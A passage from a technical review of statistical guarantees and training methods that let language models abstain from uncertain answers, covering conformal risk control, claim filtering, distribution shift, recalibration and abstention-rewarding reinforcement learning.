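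Published methods do not always apply the multiple-testing correction their proofs require. Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee with a Bonferroni correction, but their printed algorithm tests every score observed in the calibration set as a threshold at the full 5% level. It does not stop at the first failure, and it keeps the loosest threshold that passes. They call this fixed-sequence testing, but their proof does not cover it.

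*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar procedure on 1,172 school science questions, using half of them for calibration. The procedure chose among 100 thresholds without a correction. The error rate on the other half was meant to exceed 10% in at most 5% of trials, but over 500 random splits it did so in 9% to 11%, depending on the model. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set. The missing correction probably contributed, and so did chance in the test half, where the measured error rate can exceed 10% even if the true rate does not.

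### How many marked cases a guarantee needs

If the system makes no errors in *n* answers, the bound is the value of *u* at which (1 − *u*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. For a single threshold fixed in advance, the table shows how many answers an operator needs to be 95% confident that the true error rate is below a given limit.

| Errors observed | Limit of 5% | Limit of 1% | Limit of 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
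| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |

These counts include only answered cases, so at 40% coverage, getting 299 answers takes about 750 marked cases. Choosing among 100 thresholds with the Bonferroni correction raises the required number of answers from 299 to 757.

A system also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, would have only a 22% chance of giving 2,995 answers without an error.

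The choice of bound also matters. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound, which adds √(ln 20 / (2*n*)) to the observed error rate, but certifying a 1% limit with it takes 14,979 answers even when none are wrong. Dong and Shinnou tested both bounds on seven models, using a set of trivia questions split at random 100 times. At a 5% limit, the Hoeffding bound gave no acceptable threshold in any split for six of the models, while the Clopper–Pearson bound gave one in every split for four of the seven.

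### Three promises that are easy to confuse

| Promise | What a 95% guarantee or 5% limit means |
| --- | --- |
| Set coverage | On at least 95% of cases, the set of candidate answers contains a right one |
| Marginal error rate | The system gives a wrong answer on at most 5% of all cases |
| Selective error rate | At most 5% of the answers given are wrong |

Conformal prediction turns any score into a set of candidate answers, and its original guarantee is set coverage. For each calibration case, the operator records a score for how badly the right answer fits according to the model, such as the negative logarithm of its probability. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest of these scores. For a new question, the set contains every option whose score is no higher than the cutoff. If the new case resembles the calibration cases, the score of its right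 answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the set has at least a 90% chance of containing that answer.

This proof holds however good the model is. A poor model produces larger sets, and a set with all four options of a multiple-choice question always contains the right one. Set coverage therefore puts no limit on how often the model's first choice is wrong.

Open-ended questions have no fixed list of options, so the sets have to be built from sampled answers. Wang, Fan and Wang (2025), in *SAFER*, first work out how many answers to sample so that at least one is usually right, then filter out the doubtful ones. With a 5% allowance for failure at each stage, the combined limit was 9.75%. On trivia questions, the final sets from five models lacked a right answer in 7.7% to 8.9% of cases. A set with a right answer may also contain wrong ones, so the user still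 has to choose. If the largest permitted number of samples cannot meet the limit, the procedure produces no sets.

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *CAP*, train a policy that decides for each case whether to give one answer, give a set of answers or abstain. The policy kept set coverage at the 90% target, but this does not guarantee anything about the accuracy of its single answers.

The marginal and selective error rates are connected by coverage:

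$$\text{selective error rate}=\frac{\text{marginal error rate}}{\text{coverage}}$$

Suppose a system answers 200 of 1,000 cases and gets 50 of them wrong. It meets a 5% limit on the marginal error rate because it gives wrong answers in 5% of all cases, but 25% of the answers users receive are wrong.

### What the main methods guarantee and deliver

Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction to any loss that can only grow as the threshold loosens. The marginal error rate qualifies, because answering more cases can add wrong answers but never remove them. The rule is to take the loosest threshold at which

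$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

where α is the limit and *n* is the number of calibration cases. With 999 cases and a 5% limit, the system may give at most 49 wrong answers. The guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so an operator with an unlucky set may exceed the limit. It also does not carry over to the selective error rate, which falls whenever a newly accepted answer is right. Names are a poor guide here, since Salem and colleagues use "conformal risk control" for a Clopper–Pearson procedure that targets the selective rate.

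*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) introduced conformal abstention, which applies this approach to language models and uses agreement among sampled answers as the confidence score. The method kept the rate of wrong answers within the limit on several question sets. It abstained less than methods that use token probabilities on a set with long responses, and the two did about equally well on short trivia answers. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) points out that conformal risk control used in this way bounds the marginal rate, which is the probability that the system answers and is wrong. Its method targets the selective rate instead.

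COIN (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) and CIC both use an upper confidence bound to limit the selective error rate, with a target of 95% confidence. COIN avoids the Bonferroni correction by assuming that the true error rate never falls as the threshold loosens, and by requiring every stricter threshold to pass too. A few errors among the most confident answers would break that assumption. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, COIN with Qwen2.5-14B kept 85% of the right answers at a 15% error limit and all of them at 19%. Dong and Shinnou found that this model is wrong on only 16.8% of the same test when it answers everything, so a 19% limit should require little or no abstention.

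COIN also reports that the Hoeffding version often keeps more correct answers than the Clopper–Pearson version, such as 92% against 79% for one model at a 25% error limit. With the same data, the Hoeffding bound is never lower than the Clopper–Pearson bound, so it cannot justify a looser threshold. The apparent gain comes from the scoring, which gives zero to any trial whose test error exceeds the limit. The Clopper–Pearson version runs closer to the limit and exceeds it more often, so more of its trials score zero.

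CIC's results with Qwen2.5-14B and the Clopper–Pearson bound are typical for a decent confidence score. On the common-sense test, a 5% error limit gave an average error rate of 4.4% at 66% coverage, and a 10% limit gave 9.2% at 87% coverage.

Results for a weaker model, Vicuna-13B, show a limitation of the guarantee. With the error limit set at 5%, calibration failed in 86 of 100 splits, and the average error rate in the 14 that produced a threshold was 5.5%. The 95% guarantee covers all attempts at calibration, including those that produce no threshold. When most attempts fail, the few that pass may have done so by luck, so an operator using one of their thresholds should not be 95% confident that it keeps errors within the limit. Repeating the calibration on new splits until one passes would make a lucky pass more likely.

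Wang, Ye and colleagues repair LEC by starting from a strict threshold, the anchor, at which separate data have shown the error rate to be well within the limit. If the system answers 67% of cases at the anchor with a 5.4% error rate, and the limit is 20%, that leaves a reserve of 0.67 × (0.20 − 0.054) = 0.098 errors per case. The simpler of their two versions loosens the threshold only as far as this reserve would allow if every additional answer were wrong.

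The repaired method is safe but very cautious. With Qwen2.5-32B on the common-sense test, its coverage rose from 67% at the anchor to 78%, with an error rate of 7.8%. The original LEC rule answered almost every question with an error rate of 16%, still under the 20% limit. On trivia questions with a smaller model, the repaired method answered 0.4% of them. Its guarantee is also weaker than CIC's, because it holds on average over calibration sets, and the 95% confidence applies only to the check of the anchor. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) offers an even weaker guarantee, which is exact only as the calibration set grows without bound.

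An older general method, Learn then Test, treats each threshold as a hypothesis and corrects for testing many of them. It is a better choice than the repaired LEC for most operators, because it gave higher coverage in 51 of 60 comparisons and its guarantee applies to the threshold actually in use.

| Method | Rate it limits | Strength of the promise | Extra assumption | Measured result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
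| Conformal risk control | Any loss that only grows as the threshold loosens | Average over calibration sets | The loss really behaves this way | In SAFER's filtering stage, part of a 7.7–8.9% failure rate under a 9.75% limit |
| Conformal abstention | Marginal error | Average over calibration sets | As above | Within the limit on several question sets |
| COIN | Selective error | 95% confidence | Error never falls as the threshold loosens | 85% of right answers kept at a 15% limit |
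| CIC | Selective error | 95% confidence, if corrected | Thresholds fixed in advance | 4.4% error at 66% coverage, limit 5% |
| Stability-based correction | Selective error | Average, with 95% confidence in the anchor | A certified anchor; independent data splits | 7.8% error at 78% coverage, limit 20% |

These limits all concern answers marked wrong, so they are only as reliable as the marking. For trivia questions, CIC counts an answer as right if a program rates its similarity to the reference answer at 0.6 or more, and COIN's usual cutoff is 0.7. A wrong answer could be marked right under this method, because a sentence like "The canal opened in 1859" is very similar to "The canal opened in 1869".

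### Certifying a system by repeated sampling

Sometimes the operator first needs to know whether a system is good enough for a task. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes a method that asks the system each calibration question several times, typically ten, and ranks the distinct answers by frequency. The reliability level is the number of questions whose most frequent answer is acceptable, divided by the number of questions plus one. If that answer is acceptable on 93 of 99 questions, the level is 93/100, or 93%.

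Across five models and five tests, the levels ranged from 66.5% for GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. These levels are estimates, and Mouzouni calculates that a single calibration set overstates the true figure 40% to 47% of the time. An operator who needs a floor should use the 95% lower bound, which was 1.5 to 8.5 points lower in these tests. For 93 of 99, that bound is 88%.

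The method needs no access to the model's internals, and because it relies on marked answers, a mistake that the model repeats all ten times counts against the model. But the level describes the whole task, so an operator can't use it to decide which answers to withhold. The accompanying sets are meant to help with individual questions. Each set either contains an acceptable answer or carries a warning that the model may not have produced one. For weaker systems, the cutoff may require two candidate answers. If it does, every question on which the model always gives the same answer gets the warning, because it has only one candidate, and the warning no longer separates good answers from bad.

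Two procedures meant to use less computation failed. A language model acting as judge in a single call approved between 38% and 94% of the wrong answers it was given. A rule that stops sampling once the most frequent answer is identified with 95% confidence needs at least 53 samples, so it saves no samples when only ten are planned.

Despite the paper's title, its tests cover single questions, not agents that carry out many steps. A reliability level for single steps is a poor guide to reliability on a long task. If each of 20 independent steps had a 96.8% chance of success, all 20 would succeed only 52% of the time. An agent's operator should grade and certify completed tasks.

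### Deleting doubtful claims from long answers

A long answer is often partly right, so withholding all of it discards correct claims. If an answer makes ten claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 82%. If only five of the claims are kept, the chance that all five are right is 90%.

Conformal factuality, which Mohri and Hashimoto proposed in 2024, removes individual claims from an answer instead of discarding the whole answer. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) describes the steps for systems that retrieve documents before answering. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, a scoring function rates each one, the system deletes those that score at or below a threshold, and a model merges the rest into new text.

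*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) gives the formulas for the calibration, which works on whole answers. For each calibration answer, the operator finds the highest score of any wrong claim, since the threshold has to remove that claim to leave only right ones. Suppose these scores for nine calibration answers are 0, 0, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90, where 0 means no claim was wrong. For an 80% guarantee, the threshold is the eighth value, 0.70, because 80% of ten, the number of answers plus one, is eight. The table shows what happens to a new answer with five claims scored 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.40.

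| Promised chance that everything left is right | Delete claims scored at or below | Claims left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 0.60 | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| 80% | 0.70 | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 95% | No threshold is strict enough | 0 of 5 |

Nine answers are too few to support a 95% guarantee, so the only safe course is to delete every claim. An empty answer satisfies the guarantee because it contains no wrong claims.

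Because an empty answer contains no errors, the marginal error rate, measured over all filtered answers, can again be confused with the selective error rate, measured over only the answers that still contain text. If 60% of the filtered answers are empty and 10% of all answers still contain an error, a 90% guarantee is met, but a quarter of the non-empty answers contain an error. A useful report therefore gives the share of answers that are not empty, the share of claims that survive filtering, and the error rate among the non-empty answers.

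*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) studies systems that search in several stages. It measures both whether the evidence supports every remaining claim and how much of the original answer is left, since a stricter target generally means fewer claims or an empty response. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) tracks the same quantities in systems that choose what to search for next. Stricter targets left fewer answers with any claims, but the evidence fully supported more of those that remained. A claim supported by the retrieved documents can still be false, because the documents can be wrong.

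A single threshold for all questions deletes too much from some answers and too little from others. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the scale of the scores to each prompt before applying a common threshold. This may preserve text where scores are low for reasons other than error, but it cannot help if the scores rank wrong claims above right ones. COIN also objects that filtering can remove many accurate claims and leave a vague answer.

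The guarantee also covers only the individual claims, not the text that combines them, because the model that merges them can introduce a new error or drop a qualification. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, a small model, gpt-5-nano, also decides which claims count as factual, so the guarantee is strictly about that model's verdicts.

### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

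All these guarantees depend on the new cases and the calibration cases being exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability distribution. A change in the mix of questions is enough to violate this assumption. Suppose a system gets 20% of the legal questions it answers wrong, and 5% of the others. If legal questions make up 20% of those it answers in calibration, its error rate is 8%, which meets a 10% limit. If they make up 60% of those it answers after deployment, its error rate rises to 14%, even though it is no worse at either kind of question.

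In experiments by Salem and colleagues, the standard procedure exceeded its 10% error limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of easy and hard questions changed. A change in the prompt, even a routine edit to a system's instructions, can also invalidate a certified threshold, although they report that recalibrating after the change can restore the guarantee.

Models that work together can also create a shift. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), the operator calibrates models on the answers they give alone, but the models then see one another's answers and tend to conform. At a 90% target, the coverage of a Llama model's prediction sets fell to about 72%, even with a separate threshold for each model. At a 95% target, separate thresholds restored most of the lost coverage for two other models, to about 90% and 88%.

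If only the mix of cases has changed, weighting can correct for it. In the example with legal questions, each legal calibration case would count three times and each of the others half, which reproduces the new mix. But a thousand calibration cases weighted this way give only about as much precision as 500 unweighted ones. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that large weights may require larger calibration samples, and that capping the weights reduces the variation but generally introduces bias.

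The right weights are unknown for language models, so the standard approach is to train a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones and derive the weights from its output. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, explain that this fails on raw text because prompts vary in too many ways to estimate the weights reliably, and because a very unusual prompt can get so much weight that the method returns every possible answer. They first convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then replace the new prompt's weight with the largest weight among the calibration prompts. When the subject changed, coverage on MMLU was more reliable than with standard conformal prediction. The method needs unlabelled prompts from the new domain. It also assumes that the right answer to a given question stays the same, so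 it does not account for changes such as a new law that makes an old answer wrong.

Operators usually need a minimum coverage as well as a maximum error rate. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, try to certify both when the mix of cases shifts. They checked several procedures in 1,024 simulated settings. Using the estimated error rate and coverage with no margin produced statistically clear violations in 662 settings, and a weighted conformal method produced them in 40. Their own certificate had no violations. Given the true weights, it could certify 583 settings, but with estimated weights it could certify only eight.

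They then tried to transfer a question-answering system from Wikipedia passages (SQuAD) to news articles (NewsQA). The procedure did not certify any threshold, and according to estimates in a later analysis, the required coverage was unattainable at the permitted error rates. Weighting protects users by withholding certification, but it seldom restores the coverage an operator wanted.

Monitoring can at least reveal that something has changed. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) compares a classifier's recent scores with a stored sample from normal operation, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two samples in the share of scores below any given value. The comparison needs no marked cases. With 200 scores in each sample, an ordinary test at the 5% level detects a gap only if it exceeds about 14 percentage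 points, and continuous monitoring needs a stricter cutoff to avoid false alarms. *WATCH* (2025) combines monitoring with weighting, so the system can adapt to mild shifts and raise an alarm over more serious ones.

An alarm based on scores cannot detect when a system becomes wrong about a topic but remains just as confident, because the scores do not change. Only marking a sample of recent answers would reveal the errors.

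### After a model update

Updating the model changes its scores, so the old threshold can fail even if the questions stay the same. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (*Continual Calibration*, 2026) trained five small and medium-sized open models on a series of new tasks and kept the original conformal thresholds for the old ones. On average, set coverage fell by 20.6 points and accuracy by 5.4. In the most extreme case, the set coverage of Llama-3 8B fell from 92% to 61%, while its accuracy changed by at most three points.

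Measuring only accuracy would therefore miss most of the damage. However, some of the most striking figures overstate the contrast between coverage and accuracy. In one case, set coverage on MNLI, a test with three possible answers, fell from 87% to 34% after training on an unrelated task, while accuracy changed by only two points. But accuracy had started at 30%, no better than guessing, so it had little room to fall.

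In one experiment, changes in the scores of the right answers explained 89% of the variation in lost set coverage, while changes in accuracy explained 18%. Measuring these score changes requires labelled cases, but monitoring a classifier's output does not. Ten training methods designed to preserve accuracy did not help much, still leaving coverage losses of 22 to 30 points on a mixed series of tasks with Llama-3 8B. Recalibration worked much better on the same series.

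| Recalibration after the updates | Set coverage lost (points) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 33.1 |
| One threshold from the latest task only | 12.8 |
| Temperature scaling for each task | 11.4 |
| One threshold from all tasks together | 5.6 |
| A threshold for each task, from 200 stored cases | 1.8 |
| A threshold for each task, from 1,000 fresh cases | 1.1 |

The best practical option is to store 200 marked questions per task, keep them out of training and run them through the new model after every update. For multiple-choice questions, the answer key does not change, so this takes only computing time. For free-text questions, someone has to mark the new model's answers again. Two hundred questions are too few to certify a strict limit on the selective error rate, such as 1%, which requires at least 299 answers with no errors.

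## Why language models guess, and how they are trained to abstain

A threshold withholds some of a model's answers without changing the model. Developers can also train the model to guess less, and it helps to know why it guesses. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* paper that grew out of a 2025 OpenAI preprint, gives the best-known explanation. It argues that pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text, leads to errors about facts that follow no pattern. Developers then refine the model in post-training, mostly with tests and rewards that give no credit for admitting ignorance.

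### Errors from pretraining

Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid text with an easier task, judging whether a given text is valid. In their imagined test, half of the items are valid texts from the training data and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take the test, because it gives every text a probability. It labels a text valid if that probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is:

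$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here err is the chance that a text written by the model contains an error, err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of test items the model mislabels ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |*V*| is the number of valid texts. δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the cutoff and the total probability of those texts in the training data.

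Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cutoff is 1/364. Every date falls just below the cutoff, so the model labels them all invalid, including the true one. The true date makes up half of the test, so the model mislabels 50% of the items. δ is zero, so by the theorem the model's error rate is at least 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

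The proof treats texts above and below the cutoff separately. An error above the cutoff has a weight of 1/(2|*E*|) in the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice that weight. Below the cutoff, the model and the training data have about the same total probability. Valid texts account for all of it in the training data but only part of it in the model, because there are too few of them and the model gives each one too little probability. The rest of the model's probability below the cutoff goes to errors.

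A second result covers facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can't work out a birthday it has never seen, so its error rate depends on how often a question concerns an unseen fact. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this kind of quantity from the cases seen exactly once. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

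$$\text{err}\ \ge\ s-\frac{2}{|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

In this formula, *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, |*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and *N* is the number of training examples. With *s* = 20%, 364 wrong dates and δ = 0, the bound is 18% for 100 million examples, but only 8% for one million. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is at most slightly above *s*, so the bound could not be much higher.

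The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors and that people ask questions in the same proportions as in the training data. It also assumes that every question has one right answer, which is random and unrelated to the other answers, that there is only one way to write it, and that "I don't know" counts as valid. The bound is informative only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes δ small, because otherwise scaling some probabilities up or down would improve the fit to the data. They expect models to make more errors when the training data contain mistakes and people ask a different mix of questions, but they do not prove it.

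A small δ is a much weaker property than a calibrated confidence score, and it does not prevent abstention. In the birthday example, the model gives every date a probability of 0.3%, so an operator who can see that number can withhold the answer.

The bound also doesn't explain some errors. It allows for near-perfect answers about country capitals, which appear many times in the training data, and models rarely get them wrong. But publications also tend to appear many times, on web pages and in other papers' references, and models have often invented those. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. This may also explain the invented court citations, since well-known cases appear in many documents.

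### Right-or-wrong scoring

A test that gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else favours guessing over abstaining. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. This is Chow's rule with an error penalty of zero. Developers use such scores to compare models and to choose data and methods. Many also use them directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many problems and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

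A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, which is one objection to this account. Kalai and colleagues agree that errors are avoidable in this way, but argue that such a model fails at the goal of pretraining, which is to match the training text. The bound therefore describes a model fresh from pretraining, and later training can bring the error rate below it. For this reason, they expect a well-aligned model to have a large δ.

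Cleaning the data and adding examples of "I don't know" may not stop a model from guessing either. The theorem already assumes error-free data, which can include many abstentions. Writers put "unknown" where they lacked a fact, but the model may lack different facts.

Kalai and colleagues argue that some questions, such as those about unlisted birthdays, will always be unanswerable, and that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing on them. This holds even though web search and larger models may answer most of the questions that models now guess at. They concede that sorting responses into right, wrong and abstaining is deliberately simple, and leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess".

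The argument about scoring proves which strategy is best, but not how much of a real model's guessing comes from its rewards. Measuring that requires comparing models before and after training.

### What reasoning training does to abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some leave out a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. The main measure is the share of these questions on which a model abstains, and pointing out what is missing counts as abstaining. A small language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

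The most direct test of the reward explanation used Tülu 3, a series of open models published at successive stages of post-training. Abstention mostly improved as the model learned from example answers and then from preference data, which mark one response as better than another. It got worse after reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards on mathematics and on following instructions, where a program can check the result.

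In the benchmark's best-known result, reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average. This figure comes from comparing DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5 32B. Abstention also fell on mathematics and science questions, the subjects the reasoning training was meant to improve. A longer reasoning budget raised the accuracy of s1.1 but left abstention unchanged on one dataset and lowered it on another. More reasoning had a mixed effect on OpenAI's o1.

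However, both reasoning models behind the 24% figure learned mainly by imitating written reasoning, so it is weaker evidence about rewards than the Tülu result. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) also points to a cause other than rewards. It studies tool hallucination, in which a model makes up a tool call when it has no suitable tool. Reinforcement learning on tasks with tools made this more common, and so did the same training on mathematics alone. The problem also appeared in models that learned to reason by imitation and in models whose reasoning mode users can switch on. Further tests linked the increase to reasoning itself more than to reinforcement learning in general.

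The models often seem to detect that a question is unanswerable. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models expressed doubt more often in their reasoning than in their final answers, which were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but do not abstain accordingly. If so, training has to get models to abstain when they are uncertain, which should be easier than teaching them to recognize uncertainty.

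Newer models show the same effect. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models that plan a robot's actions, using 6,069 instructions paired with images. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest abstention rate, at 39.0%, and Qwen 3.5 27B the lowest, at 9.2%. More reasoning effort lowered the abstention rate for GPT 5.4, and model size made little difference.

### Rewards that make guessing costly

If right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing, the obvious remedy is to change the reward. The table shows the average reward for an answer with a 30% chance of being right, where *q* is the model's stated confidence and *w* is a weight that grows with the answer's rank by confidence.

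| Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstaining | Average for a 30% guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right-or-wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Three-way | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Stated threshold of 75% | 1 | −3 | 0 | −1.8 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 1 − (1 − *q*)² | −*q*² | Not an option | −0.4 if *q* is 100%, +0.09 if *q* is 30% |
| Ranking reward | +*w* | −*w* | Not an option | −0.83 if ranked first of four, −0.10 if ranked last |

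Under the three-way reward used in TruthRL, abstaining scores better on average than giving an answer with less than a 50% chance of being right. Penalties of this kind change behaviour. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-14B with a penalty for errors and another with a right-or-wrong reward. They scored both on trivia questions at required confidence levels of 60% and 80%, using a scale on which always abstaining scores zero. The model trained with the penalty averaged +0.034 points per question, while the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward averaged −0.133.

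#### Paying for honest confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) let the model answer every question but require it to state its confidence. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence (the Brier score). The model therefore does best by stating the true probability *p* that its answer is right. Its average reward is then *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The model can still guess, but it loses reward on average if it overstates its confidence, and the operator can withhold answers given with low confidence.

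The logarithmic score would not work here, although it is also strictly proper. If the model reports its confidence honestly, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn zero, so the model would learn to give that instead.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. Compared with right-or-wrong training, accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.37 to 0.03, and AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69. The average token probability of the answer, which needs no special training, had a slightly higher AUROC of 0.72.

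On six unfamiliar datasets, right-or-wrong training worsened the ECE from 0.40 to 0.46, while the new reward cut it to 0.21. The new reward also had the best AUROC on these datasets, 0.68, compared with 0.60 for token probability. Its main advantage over scores that take less compute was therefore on new subjects.

#### Training across stated thresholds

A single model could serve users with different needs if it adjusted to a threshold stated in the prompt. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried to train this directly. They gave each training problem a random threshold *t* and penalized wrong answers by *t*/(1 − *t*), which makes answering worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above *t*. The attempt failed because the model mostly did not adjust to the threshold and abstained too often even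 when wrong answers carried no penalty.

They then asked the model to state a confidence *q*, counted it as answering whenever *q* was at least *t*, and averaged the reward over all thresholds. After rescaling the rewards to run from −1 to 1, they got 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, which is the same reward that Damani and colleagues used. Rewarding a model for honest confidence is therefore equivalent to training it for all thresholds at once, with equal weight on each.

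With this reward, a small model, Qwen3-4B, reached an AUROC of 0.902 on 100 very hard mathematics problems, compared with 0.786 after ordinary training. GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.706 on the same problems, although it solved 68% of them and the small model solved 39.5%. Ordinary training also produced a good confidence score as a by-product, because the reinforcement learning method trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. The critic's predictions had an AUROC of 0.881 and the lowest calibration error of any score tested.

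Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill that transfers to other subjects, but their results only partly support this. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the model became better at ranking its answers by confidence, and its AUROC rose from 0.561 before training to 0.704 after it. But its confidence was still far too high. It answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, and its calibration error was 0.459. Its Brier score was 0.341, much worse than the 0.055 it would have scored with a constant confidence of 5.8%.

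They also trained the model to give a confidence for each step of a solution, although the reward depended only on the final answer. Multiplying these values can hide overconfidence in individual steps, because ten steps at 80% give 11%, which is suitably low for a wrong solution. Using the lowest value instead encourages the model to identify the weakest step. This raised the AUROC for individual steps from 0.741 to 0.788.

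#### Training for the risk-coverage curve

Calibrated confidence scores can still rank answers poorly, so *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rewards the ranking. The method pools many answers, sorts them by stated confidence and weights each by its contribution to the area under the risk-coverage curve. With four answers, the weights from least to most confident are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08. A right answer adds its weight to the reward and a wrong one subtracts it, so a probable error lowers the reward least when it is ranked as the least confident answer.

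The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B trained on HotpotQA, with the error rates calculated from the reported accuracy.

| Training | Error at 50% coverage, HotpotQA | Error at 50% coverage, six other datasets | ECE, HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.2% | 45.1% | 0.57 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 58.2% | 46.9% | 0.56 |
| Brier penalty | 49.6% | 44.7% | 0.05 |
| Ranking reward | 42.8% | 40.5% | 0.24 |

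The ranking reward did best at equal coverage, but the Brier penalty gave by far the best calibration. The ranking reward's formula suggests why it calibrated less well. If the other answers stay fixed, an answer with a 60% chance of being right and one with a 99% chance both earn the most at the very top of the ranking. This pushes stated confidence towards the extremes.

In a test on medical examination questions, Luo and colleagues set a target of 75% accuracy. The model trained with the ranking reward reached the target only when it was limited to answers with a stated confidence of 100%. It answered 38 of 1,273 questions (3.0%) and got 30 right (78.9%). The model trained with the Brier penalty answered 18 (1.4%) and got 13 right (72.2%). These numbers are too small to tell the methods apart.

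Two other methods build selective answering into training. *Calibrating LLMs for Selective Prediction* adds it to fine-tuning and reports better abstention than standard methods, with high accuracy, on trivia, common-sense and medical questions. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from an error tolerance and finds the confidence threshold that gives the most coverage within it. The model is rewarded for right answers with confidence above the threshold and wrong answers with confidence below it, and penalized otherwise. For example, a wrong answer with 70% confidence earns a reward when the threshold is 90% and a penalty when it is 50%. Training on several tolerances is meant to make the confidence score useful at all of them.

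### Trained abstention against a simple threshold

A model that decides for itself when to abstain may make fewer errors merely because it answers fewer questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) remove this advantage in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* by comparing methods at the same coverage. A method can then lower its error rate only by answering more accurately or by choosing better which answers to withhold.

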